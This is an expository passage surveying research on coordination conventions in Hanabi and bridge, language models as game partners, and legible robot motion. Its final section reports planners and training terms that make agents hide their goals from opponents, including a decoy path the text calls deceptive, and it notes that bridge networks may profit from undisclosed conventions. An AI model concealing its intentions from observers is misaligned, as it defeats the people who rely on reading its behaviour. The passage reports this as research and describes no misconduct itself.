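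Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people rely on such meanings. For 9,017 plays in games between people on a Hanabi website, they calculated how likely each card was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. The cards failed 26 percentage points less often than calculated. Regulars on the site have a published system of conventions, so the difference would probably be smaller for casual players.

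### High scores that don't carry over

Self-play agents also develop extra meanings, but these differ between training runs. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method called SAD, using four network designs and three runs of each. Agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with themselves and 2.52 with one another. In one pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to get its partner to discard the partner's first card, but the partner took the hint as a request to play its second.

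The drop from self-play to cross-play can be even steeper with more players. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained agents with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. At a low setting of the entropy bonus, two-player teams scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play, while four-player teams scored 24.59 and 0.31.

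### Nine equal levers and a worse one

Hu and colleagues explain the problem with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten unlabelled levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

A self-play run settles at random on one of the nine levers that pay 1. Agents from two separate runs therefore choose the same lever with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one that a stranger can tell apart from the rest. Self-play avoids that lever because partners who train together can earn 1 by agreeing on any of the others.

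The researchers' remedy, other-play, trains a policy to maximize

$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and *J* is their expected joint score. Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, which are all the ways to relabel its parts without changing the game, and φ is one of them picked at random. The policy therefore has to do well with a partner that plays the same way under different labels.

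In the lever game, relabelling can swap the nine levers worth 1 with one another, but it can't move the tenth, which is worth 0.9. If a policy picks one of the nine, its partner is equally likely to pick any of them, so the two match one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. If the policy picks the tenth lever, its partner does too, and they score 0.9.

In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable but the numbers aren't, because players have to add cards in numerical order. The colours can be relabelled in 120 ways, and during training each agent sees them under its own random relabelling. A private code in which red means "play" and blue means "discard" then fails, because one player's red may be the other's blue.

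Other-play raised SAD's cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and from 17.65 to 22.07 when the agents also had to predict whether their own cards were playable. Their self-play scores stayed at about 24.

Other-play doesn't remove a private code that relabelling leaves unchanged. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to get its partner to play its fifth card. Shuffling the colours doesn't affect that code, and a partner from another training run still can't know it. Other-play also requires the designers to know the game's symmetries in advance.

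Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Teams lost their last life in 45 per cent of games with the other-play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent, but in this test they kept the points they had scored. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. So even a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee that people will understand an agent, especially if the test partners share its design.

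Companies that agreed to use other-play would still each write their own code for it. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by varying details such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones. This suggests that other-play agents can work together despite such differences, but the study included no people and no agents trained by other methods.

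### Reading past actions as random

Many of the same researchers later developed a method that doesn't need a list of symmetries. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) illustrate it with a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a lamp that Bob sees, which loses no points, or remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, which loses 5. She can also end the game, which earns 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns half a point.

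Self-play agents signal with the lamp, but "on" means cat in some runs and dog in others. As a result, about half the pairs of agents from different runs scored 10 and the rest scored −10.

In off-belief learning, an agent interprets everything that has happened so far as if a fixed, known policy π₀ had done it, but assumes that all players will follow the new policy π₁ from now on. It values a situation as

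$$V(h)=\sum_{w}P_0(w\mid h)\,V_1(w)$$

Here *h* is what the player has seen and done, and *w* is a complete history of the game that is consistent with *h* and includes what is hidden from that player. P₀(*w* | *h*) is the probability of *w* given *h* if everyone has followed π₀ so far, and V₁(*w*) is the expected score if everyone follows π₁ from then on.

Suppose π₀ acts at random. A random Alice switches the lamp on equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob learns nothing from it. Guessing would earn him nothing on average, so he takes the half point. But if Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the animal whatever her reasons were, and guesses correctly. Alice can therefore expect 0.5 points from the lamp, 1 from ending the game and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it. Every run should reach this answer, and the experiments confirmed this.

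Alice expects Bob to act sensibly from then on. If she expected his future actions to be random as well, showing him the animal would waste 5 points, so she would end the game.

In Hanabi, this first level of off-belief learning yields agents that rely on the literal content of hints. Second-level agents interpret past actions as if first-level agents had taken them. Because first-level agents tend to share useful facts, second-level agents also take a hint as a sign that the card matters. Each further level interprets actions as if agents from the level below had taken them.

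The table gives average two-player scores. The last column is for games with an agent trained to imitate recorded human play. Other-play scores slightly lower in cross-play here than in the earlier study because the researchers retrained it with a different network.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
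| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

More recently, Forkel and colleagues got equally good cross-play from ordinary self-play by raising the weight of the entropy bonus from 0.01 to 0.05. After training, they had the agents always take their most probable action. Cross-play scores rose from 15.45 to 24.45 with two players and from 0.31 to 24.10 with four, while self-play scores hardly changed.

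The game with a lead car, a lamp and a follower shows why this works. Its average reward is *xy*, where *x* measures how far the lamp depends on the turn and *y* how far the follower's choice depends on the lamp. Near zero, an entropy bonus with weight α changes the total, apart from a constant, to roughly

$$xy-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(x^2+y^2\right)$$

If α is below 1, a small chance association between lamp and turn grows into one of the two full codes at random. If α is above 1, the bonus pushes *x* and *y* back to zero and no code develops. Forkel and colleagues proved more generally that, for policies stored as tables, exact gradient training with a large enough bonus always leads to the same policy, which is unchanged by any of the game's symmetries.

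A bonus that large can also prevent useful behaviour. When the researchers raised the deduction for showing Bob the animal to 8 points, Alice could still have earned 2 points by showing it, but she ended the game for 1 because a partner with such a large bonus guesses too erratically. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn the game well.

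### What agents lose without conventions

First-level off-belief agents score about three points less when playing with each other than agents with private codes do, a modest loss in exchange for being able to play with strangers. But when paired with the agent that imitates people, even fourth-level agents score only 16.76. Part of the shortfall must come from the imitator's own mistakes, but off-belief agents also have no way to learn the conventions people use.

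Fukushima and colleagues' measure suggests that these agents read more into hints than their literal content, especially at higher levels. Cards played by first-level agents failed 1.6 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints predicted. By the fifth level, the difference was 21.7 points, not far below that for human pairs. But the agents derive the extra meanings from the literal game rather than from human custom.

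People may keep reading extra meaning into hints from an agent that doesn't intend any. Fukushima and colleagues also analysed an older experiment in which people played with three hand-written programs. Based only on what the hints literally said, the cards people played were 38 to 41 per cent likely to fail, whichever program they played with. With Outer, the only program that didn't choose its hints by reasoning about intent, 34.4 per cent of the cards actually failed, compared with as few as 14.4 per cent with the others. Two participants made about half of the plays, but the difference between Outer and the others also appeared when the researchers compared the same people's games with different programs.

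A turn signal depends on convention even more than a Hanabi hint does, because it has no literal content. If cars were trained by off-belief learning from a random starting policy, first-level cars would ignore one another's lamps, since a random driver's lamp is unrelated to its next turn. They would then gain nothing by using their own lamps truthfully, so second-level cars would have no reason to watch the lamps either, and the same holds at every level. Cars trained by other-play would also leave the lamps unused if the list of symmetries included swapping left and right lamps. Both methods protect bystanders from private codes, but cars trained in these ways would not learn the public turn-signal convention either.

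Another option is to train agents with a wider range of partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) block some of a game's states during training to create variants in which partners play less well. They report strong results with unfamiliar partners, including people. Variety helps an agent cope with many conventions, but the agent has to learn the particular convention people use from people, as the self-play cars did when their training was anchored to human driving data.

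### Bridge, where opponents have a right to know the code

Unlike Hanabi, where all the players are on the same team, bridge has two teams of two. Before playing their cards, the players bid for the right to set the target. A bid names a number of tricks (rounds to win) and a trump suit, or no trumps, and must be higher than the last. Partners use low bids to describe their hands to each other, and some partnerships have hundreds of pages of notes on what their bids mean.

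Opponents in bridge are bystanders to a partnership, but they hear its bids, and how they interpret them affects how well they play. The rules require partnerships to keep opponents fully informed of their bidding system. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart, Burch and colleagues, 2020) reports that tournament players do this by disclosing their agreements in advance and during the deal, and that they are also limited in which agreements they may make.

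A self-taught network has no such notes to hand over, because its agreements exist only in its weights. Lockhart and colleagues, like earlier researchers, ignored the disclosure rules in their experiments. They note that earlier networks, which learned without reference to human bidding, may have won some points by confusing opponents with unexpected conventions, a tactic that would be illegal in the full game. The usual test opponent is WBridge5, a program that has won the world computer championship six times and bids much as people do. *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (Kita, Koyamada and colleagues, 2024) reports a later learned bidder that does better against WBridge5 than earlier methods, but such a score doesn't show whether an agent bids well or is merely hard to understand.

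Disclosure might be possible without written notes. To choose a bid, Lockhart and colleagues' agent samples possible deals and uses its model of the players to discard those that make the bids so far unlikely. The same procedure could give opponents a sample of hands on which a network makes a given bid. People would still have to turn the sample into an explanation short enough to use at the table.

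A simpler solution is to keep the network within a bidding system that people already know. Lockhart and colleagues started with a million deals played by WBridge5 using Standard American Yellow Card, a simple system popular with casual partners online. Their network learned to imitate WBridge5's bids, with 93.9 per cent accuracy on new deals. They then improved the network in rounds, each time searching for better bids and training the network to make them. The partner in these searches was always the original imitation network in one version, and the latest copy of the network in the other.

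The table gives results per deal in IMPs, the tournament scale for score differences. The improved versions add a search at play time. The first column shows the gain from replacing one player in a WBridge5 pair with the agent, and the second shows the margin by which two copies of the agent beat a WBridge5 pair.

| Training | As a partner for WBridge5 | As a pair against WBridge5 |
|---|---|---|
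| Imitation only | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| Improved with a fixed partner | +0.48 | +0.56 |
| Improved with its own copies | +0.12 | +0.85 |

The fixed partner keeps the meanings from changing because it never learns new ones. If the agent tries a private convention, the partner misreads it and the pair loses points. Staying within the system reduced the winning margin from 0.85 to 0.56.

The version trained with its own copies was free to drift from the human system, but it was still a slightly better partner for WBridge5 than another WBridge5. Lockhart and colleagues attribute this to its strong start and cautious updates. It went through only 16 rounds of improvement, so the result doesn't show that the agent would keep the human system through a much longer training run.

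Confusing the opponents can't explain all the gains. On about a fifth of the deals, one side never bid, whichever agents were playing, so its opponents could not have profited from errors in its bidding. On these deals, the best agents still gained 0.24 IMPs a deal as partners and 0.37 as pairs.

One of the researchers, an expert player, also played with the agent trained with the fixed partner, using the version without the added search. The agent was a better partner than WBridge5 by 0.97 IMPs a deal, but this could easily be chance, with only 32 deals and a standard error of 0.76. The expert's judgement that the agent kept to the Standard American system is more useful here, because an opponent could look that system up.

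### Language models as partners

Language models learn human conventions from text before they play, which should help them play with strangers. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models at Hanabi, most of them from 2025. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Teams kept their points after losing their last life, so the models' scores are inflated relative to those of agents tested under the stricter rule, which takes those points away.

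Pairs of different models scored between what the weaker and the stronger model each scored with copies of itself. But different SAD agents did far worse with each other than with copies of themselves. A plausible reason for the difference is that the models learned from much of the same human text, though they also play more simply and have fewer elaborate codes for a partner to misread.

In the cat-and-dog game, where human text offers no settled convention, newer models had the same problem as self-play agents. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, told models that their partners had been developed independently. The safest choice was therefore to remove the barrier for a sure 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that neither code was inherently better but still used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to naturally mean dog.

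More capable models were not reliably better at this. GPT-5.2 removed the barrier about 75 per cent of the time, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so at most 11 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort but did so 74 per cent of the time at high effort. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, nearly always removed it. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the barrier only about 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it switched the lamp on for both cats and dogs, so even a copy could not have understood the signal.

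The models also misunderstood each other in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers. This often happened because the player receiving a hint interpreted it using a convention from human play, that partners hint only at cards the team will eventually play, but the player giving the hint wasn't following that convention. Players can rely on a human convention only if they can tell whether their partner is using it too.

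Hayler and colleagues then gave every model the same short instruction to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be swapped for another. In the cat-and-dog game, all the pairs they tested now removed the barrier and scored 5. The instruction did not raise scores in the small version of Hanabi.

The instruction also made models too cautious in a ten-round version of the cat-and-dog game, where partners have time to establish a code. Without it, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both took the safe 5 points in every round and finished with 50. Hayler and colleagues say off-belief agents would do much the same, because they would treat even a signal that had worked in earlier rounds as random.

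## Robot arms that show which object they will reach for

People expect a hand to move more or less directly towards the object it will pick up, so a reaching arm is less able than a lamp to carry a private meaning that outsiders don't know. If a robot's hand veers to the right, an observer can rule out the cup on the left without learning a code. Roboticists first used this expectation to plan motion that shows its goal early, and later to train policies that move the same way.

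Most of this work builds on *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013), which distinguishes legible motion, which quickly reveals the goal to an observer who doesn't know it, from predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) illustrates the difference with handwriting. People write more clearly than usual when someone else has to read the result, but such careful writing would be unexpected in a diary.

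The two properties conflict when objects stand close together. A hand that moves straight to the right-hand cup is predictable, but its path is only a cue, and for much of the way it could be going to either cup. If the hand first swings out to the right as a signal, an observer can tell sooner which cup it will reach for, though the path is longer and less expected.

### An observer who expects short paths

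To move legibly, a robot needs some model of how people infer its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa base theirs on psychology experiments suggesting that people interpret a movement, even a robot's, as an efficient way to reach some goal. In their model, an observer considers every path possible, but the probability they assign to a path falls exponentially as its inefficiency rises. Inefficiency can be measured by, for example, the path's length.

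For each possible goal, the observer works out how likely the movement so far would be if the arm were heading there, and Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into probabilities for the goals. Adding up every way in which the arm could finish its movement is hard, so planners usually count only the cheapest way. This gives

$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\left(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}]-C^*_G(Q)\right)}{\exp\left(-C^*_G(S)\right)}\,P(G)$$

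Here ξ is the path, *S* is where the hand started and *Q* is where it is now. *C*[ξ<sub>S→Q</sub>] is the cost of the path so far, *C*\*<sub>G</sub>(*Q*) is the lowest possible cost of getting from *Q* to goal *G*, and *P*(*G*) is the goal's probability before the arm moves. The fraction compares the arm's apparent trip to *G* with the best trip it could have made from *S*, so *G* becomes less probable as the detour gets larger.

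The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal *G*\* over the whole movement:

$$\text{Legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

*T* is the duration of the movement, and *f*(*t*) is a weight, commonly *T* − *t*, that makes early moments count more. The predictability score is exp(−*C*[ξ]), so the path with the lowest *C* is always the most predictable.

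Suppose the hand starts at (0,0), the true goal is at (1,3), a rival object is at (−1,3), and the cost is the length of the path. After 1.41 units on the straight path, the hand is 1.75 units from the true goal and 2.20 from the rival. Both objects were equally far from the start, so the probability the observer gives the true goal depends only on the difference of 0.45, and is 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.45</sup>), or 0.61. If the hand instead travels the same distance to (1,1), it is 2 units from the true goal and 2.83 from the rival, and the probability is 0.70.

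The table compares these paths with a third, whose initial direction makes the observer most confident after 1.41 units. After that distance, all three continue straight to the goal at constant speed.

| Path | Probability of true goal after 1.41 units | Legibility score | Predictability score | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.042 | 3.16 |
| By way of (1,1) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 3.41 (8% longer) |
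| By way of (1.28, 0.60) | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.022 | 3.83 (21% longer) |

A small detour provides most of the gain in legibility. Increasing the extra path length from 8 to 21 per cent raises the legibility score by just 0.02, but a planner that maximises only that score would still choose the longer path.

The formula's term for the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the observer compares goals. If the hand waved about for a minute and then came to (1,1), the modelled observer would still give the true goal a probability of 0.70. The score therefore doesn't penalise strange-looking paths. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026), a planner that optimised legibility produced increasingly extreme paths as the researchers raised the number of rounds from 80 to 1,000.

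*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) tested paths from a planner that starts with the predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to make it more legible. The exaggerated paths made the goal significantly easier for novice users to infer, as long as the planner limited how unpredictable they could become. Beyond that limit, the motion confused people, and they became significantly less confident about what the robot intended. The planner therefore has to stay within what the paper calls a trust region, where paths are unusual enough to reveal the goal but not so unusual that the observer model no longer describes how people interpret them.

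Their user studies included three characters of increasing complexity: a point on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human. In the early studies, people watched recorded videos of reaches towards one of two objects, and they distinguished predictable from legible motion largely in line with the theory. Dragan's thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015), describes later work in which a person and a robot shared a physical task. In that work, predictable and legible motion improved the team's performance and made people more comfortable with the robot.

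### What supplies the legibility in a learned policy

This kind of planner computes each path separately, using a formula that engineers wrote. A policy has to learn to be legible during training, and researchers have used several methods to teach this.

A robot arm can learn to show which object it will reach for by using people's guesses as feedback. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human-Robot Interactions*, Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017) had an observer guess the robot's goal and built the reward from those guesses. The policy improved by direct search, which tries variations of a movement and keeps those that earn more reward. This method needs no theory of how people infer goals, but someone has to watch the robot while it learns. According to *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022), policies that learn legibility directly also tend to need retraining, and often new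 data, when the arrangement of objects changes.

Another way is to put a modelled observer into the reward. In a policy-legible Markov decision process, the agent's reward for taking action *a* in situation *x* is the probability that an observer would assign to its true goal after seeing only that action:

$$r_{\text{leg}}(x,a)=P(r_n\mid x,a)$$

Each possible goal *n* has its own task reward *r<sub>n</sub>*, so inferring the goal means inferring which reward the agent is pursuing. An action earns a high reward if it makes sense for the true goal but little sense for the others.

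Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, used this reward to train the leader of a two-agent team. The agents had to collect six food items on a grid, and both were needed to pick up each item. Only the leader knew the order, so the follower had to infer each target from the leader's movements. The researchers first trained both agents to do the task efficiently, then froze the follower's policy and trained the leader on the legible reward. The leader therefore learned to make its targets clear to a teammate that wasn't adapting to it.

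Teams with a legible leader finished significantly sooner than teams with an efficient leader on five of seven grid sizes, with about 250 games played on each size. On the other two, they saved about one step out of 39 or 55. On the larger grids, the follower identified the next item 8 to 17 steps sooner. The follower wasted fewer steps on the wrong item, which made up for the leader's longer routes.

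Legibility helped less when the targets could run away. In a second task, two hunters had to surround seven prey one after another. On the smallest grid, teams with a legible leader took about 90 steps and the other teams took 113, but on the two larger grids both were about equally fast. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader who spends time signalling gives the prey more time to escape or bunch together.

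Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, kept the task reward and added a legibility term to it. Their agent crossed tunnels with patches of several colours, and each policy had learned to walk on one colour. They changed the value *Q* that the agent assigns to an action into

$$Q_{\text{leg}}(\pi,s,a)=Q(\pi,s,a)+\alpha\log P(\pi\mid a,s)$$

where *P*(π | *a*, *s*) is the probability that a modelled observer would attribute the action *a* in state *s* to policy π. The observer is a copy of the agent's own model, hence the mirror. With α at zero, the legibility score was 0.30 and the agent got through the tunnel 99 per cent of the time. With α at 1, the figures were 0.48 and 95 per cent, and with α at 5 they were 0.51 and 87 per cent. As in the reaching example, the last bit of legibility was by far the most expensive.

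A policy can sometimes become much easier to read with hardly any visible change. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) trained a simulated aircraft to stay near a point on the ground. A separate program tried to estimate the aircraft's position and velocity from its steering commands alone. An aircraft that circles exactly around the target keeps a constant bank angle, so its steering doesn't show where on the circle it is.

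The researchers then trained a second policy with an additional reward for accurate estimates. After 200 seconds, the estimator's average position error was 12 metres for this policy, compared with 274 metres for the policy trained only on the task. Much of the difference came from the 32 per cent of task-only runs in which the estimator lost track of the aircraft. Without those runs, the task-only policy's error was 22 metres. The second policy also flew the aircraft in rough circles, but centred them slightly to one side, and it earned about 1 per cent less task reward.

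But the policy's actions contained more information only for an observer that could decode them. The estimator had a copy of the policy it was watching, whereas a bystander has none and might learn nothing from an off-centre circle.

A third source of legibility is the demonstrations used in imitation learning. Several recent systems use a diffusion policy, a network that learns from demonstrations to turn random noise into a sequence of movements by removing the noise step by step. Such a policy can reproduce several ways of doing the same task, and designers can steer it towards one of them.

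Legibility Diffuser (Bronars, Cheng and Xu, 2024) steers the policy as it generates a path. A guidance term pulls the path away from the other object as the hand moves toward its target, and a designer sets the strength of the pull manually. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) criticize this method for producing only the most legible kind of path, since a direct path might be better when the robot needs to move quickly.

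Legibility Modulator makes the legibility of a robot's motion adjustable. To build it, the researchers generated curves of many shapes between a starting point and a goal, scored each with a simple observer model, and ranked them from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible). One network learned to draw a path for any requested rank, and another learned to turn the path into robot actions. The middle of the ranking represents predictable motion, although the ranking doesn't guarantee that the path there is the shortest.

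They tested the dial at its most legible setting on a simulated arm that had to reach one of two blocks. They scored how far the arm stayed from the wrong block, giving more weight to early moments. For one of the blocks, an ordinary diffusion policy scored 3.05, Legibility Diffuser 3.85 and Legibility Modulator 3.88. The most legible of the training curves scored 3.94.

In *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*, Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations and froze it. They then trained one small add-on network on the most legible fifth of the demonstrations and another on the most efficient fifth. The robot uses the legible add-on when another possible target lies inside an ellipse drawn between its hand and the goal, and the efficient one otherwise.

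The table gives their results for reaching one of two blocks in simulation. Separation measures how far the hand stays from the wrong block, and efficiency measures how short the path is. The researchers scaled both by the range found in the demonstrations, so higher is better.

| Policy | Separation, ambiguous scene | Efficiency, ambiguous scene | Separation, clear scene | Efficiency, clear scene |
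|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| With add-on networks | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Legibility Diffuser kept the hand farthest from the wrong block but took long detours even where nobody could have confused the two blocks. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to it, because no official code was available and Jacquet Crétides and colleagues had to rebuild it and choose its settings. They acknowledge that their own system is unlikely to produce motion more legible than the best demonstrations, because it learns legibility only from demonstrations. Their system also ran on a real arm, where it took about five seconds to compute a movement.

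All of these policies needed something beyond the task to become legible: an observer's guesses, a modelled observer, a push away from the rival object or a selection of demonstrations. Versions trained without these additions scored lower. The ordinary diffusion policy stayed about as far from the wrong block as its demonstrations did on average (0.52 against 0.46), so it copied whatever legibility they contained. The task-only aircraft comes closest to an exception. It was fairly easy to track while it flew towards its target, because heading for a goal gives observers cues, but it became hard to track once it started circling and the task no longer produced those cues.

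### Crowded tables and real people

Researchers have judged most of these policies by formulas, usually with only two objects to choose from. A third object can undo the benefit of a detour, because bending away from one object often means bending towards another. Suppose the reaching example also has an object at (3,3), to the right of the true goal. After 1.41 units on the straight path, the modelled observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.41, more than either of the others. If the hand goes to (1,1) instead, the true goal gets only 0.37 and the object on the right gets 0.47. A robot that overlooked the third object, or assumed that the observer would overlook it, would take this detour to signal its goal and mislead the observer.

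In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested two planners on real Baxter robots in front of 40 people. One table held five objects in a row, and the other held 20 in disorder. The robot stopped partway through each reach, and participants ranked up to five objects it might be reaching for. One planner, based on earlier work by Bodden and colleagues, kept the hand high until it was above the target and then lowered it. The new planner treated the other objects as if they repelled the hand, so the hand steered around them.

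With both planners, people's guesses were significantly farther from the right object on the cluttered table than on the tidy one. The new planner did significantly better than the old one on the cluttered table, especially early in the reach, but no better on the tidy table. The usual kind of legibility test, with a few well-spaced objects, would therefore have missed the difference between the planners. Many participants said that sharp turns confused them and asked for smoother or straighter motion, which is some evidence that the trust region matters outside the laboratory examples it came from.

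Inferring the goal earlier also doesn't necessarily change what people do. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise an arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. If participants thought the arm was about to make a mistake, they could take hold of it and guide it to the right place. Each participant saw 64 attempts with one kind of motion: legible, predictable, or illegible, where the arm first moved towards holes it wasn't going to use.

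The kind of motion had no significant effect on how accurately people predicted whether the robot would fail or succeed, but how often the robot failed did matter. When it usually failed, people missed 11 per cent of its failures and interrupted 2 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded. When it usually succeeded, they missed 3 per cent of its failures and interrupted 10 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded.

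Legibility may have made so little difference because people corrected the arm late. With both legible and predictable motion, they stepped in when the arm had on average only 4 to 16 per cent of its path left. By then the goal is usually clear even from a straight path, so legible motion no longer has an advantage. Legibility may be more valuable when people have to act early, such as when a pedestrian must decide whether an approaching car is braking to let them cross. The study was also small, with ten people for each combination of motion and reliability, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

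### When the observer model is wrong

The formula for the reaching example assumes a particular weight that the observer places on path length. If that weight were doubled, the observer would assign the true goal a probability of 0.71 instead of 0.61 on the straight path, and 0.84 instead of 0.70 at (1,1). Misjudging the weight is fairly harmless because the same path remains more legible, though the robot may exaggerate its motion more or less than it needs to.

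A robot's reach is harder to interpret if the observer judges it differently than the robot expects. In Shi and colleagues' model, the observer's guess depends only on how near the hand is to each object, not on where the hand started. If one object is much nearer, that observer favours it before the arm has moved, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's observer starts undecided. A robot reaching for the farther object would therefore have to correct a first impression under Shi and colleagues' model only. Both models are plausible, and only tests with people can show which is more accurate for a given scene.

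The observer may also not see the whole movement. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni considered robot waiters in a restaurant, where a customer needs to know whether the robot is coming to their table. Earlier methods could put the most informative part of the path outside the customer's field of view. Their method models where each observer is looking and puts the legible movements there. They tested it in an online study with 300 people.

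People and robots can also understand the task differently. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) argue that a robot needs a model of the observer's model of the robot. For example, the same actions may point clearly to one goal for a robot with information about which doors are locked, and to another for a person without it. If the two models differ enough, the person may find the plan hard to read even though the robot has calculated that it is perfectly clear, and the robot then has to explain itself another way.

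Wallkötter and colleagues propose learning the observer model from data. Researchers already test legible motion by showing people part of a movement and asking them to guess the goal. Their method, SLOT-V, uses the share of people who choose each object as a training target for a neural network. The network estimates how strongly each position along the path suggests each goal and can then score new paths. Because it learns about observers rather than about one task, it works with arrangements and numbers of objects that it hasn't seen.

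In the experiments, however, the training targets came from four existing formulas, not from people. The network imitated those formulas closely, so it is flexible enough to replace them, but the experiments don't show whether it would describe human observers any better. For now, a policy trained on the network's scores would inherit the assumptions of whichever formula supplied the training targets.

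### Showing a goal to some and hiding it from others

A robot that can work out what makes its goal clear can also work out what hides it. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, did both with a single additional term in the reward:

$$J=\mathbb{E}[r]+\beta\, I(A;G\mid S)$$

The first part is the usual task reward. The second is the mutual information between the agent's action *A* and its goal *G*, given the situation *S*. Training favours actions that differ between goals when β is positive, and actions that are the same for every goal, for as long as the task allows, when β is negative.

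The agent can learn to share or hide its goal without a partner or opponent to practise with. In two simple games, a second agent that depended on knowing the goal then earned more reward when the first had learned to share it and less when the first had learned to hide it.

Like the signalling loss that Eccles and colleagues used, the information term does not favour signals whose meanings strangers would expect. For a moving agent, the task reward discourages signalling one object by first moving towards another, because setting off in the wrong direction takes longer. Dragan and Srinivasa's score avoids the problem by assuming in advance what the observer will expect, though that assumption may be wrong.

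Yammanuru and colleagues study the case where friends and opponents watch at the same time. Their planner, DUBIOUS, optimises each path directly rather than using a learned policy. Every observer sees only part of the area and has a weight between −1 and 1. The planner tries to make the visible part of the path legible to observers with positive weights and illegible to those with negative ones. Illegibility is defined as 1 minus the legibility score.

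The planner has two strategies against an opponent. In the decoy strategy, the robot moves as if towards another goal while the opponent can see it, and turns towards its real goal as late as possible. In the other, it stays out of the opponent's view. By the definitions used for turn signals, the decoy is deceptive, since the planner chooses a misleading movement for the robot's benefit. Staying out of view withholds a signal without sending a false one. The designers asked for concealment here, but evolved robots have also come to hide information without being told to.

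The table gives the legibility score for each observer in three simulated scenes.

| Scene and path | Friend | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Views overlap partly: straight path | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Views overlap partly: decoy | 0.539 | 0.294 |
| Views overlap partly: out of opponent's view | 0.540 | 0 |
| Opponent (weight −0.25) sees all that the friend sees: straight path | 0.431 | 0.442 |
| Same scene: decoy | 0.390 | 0.400 |
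| Friend (weight 0.25) sees all that the opponent sees: straight path | 0.442 | 0.431 |
| Same scene: decoy | 0.369 | 0.368 |

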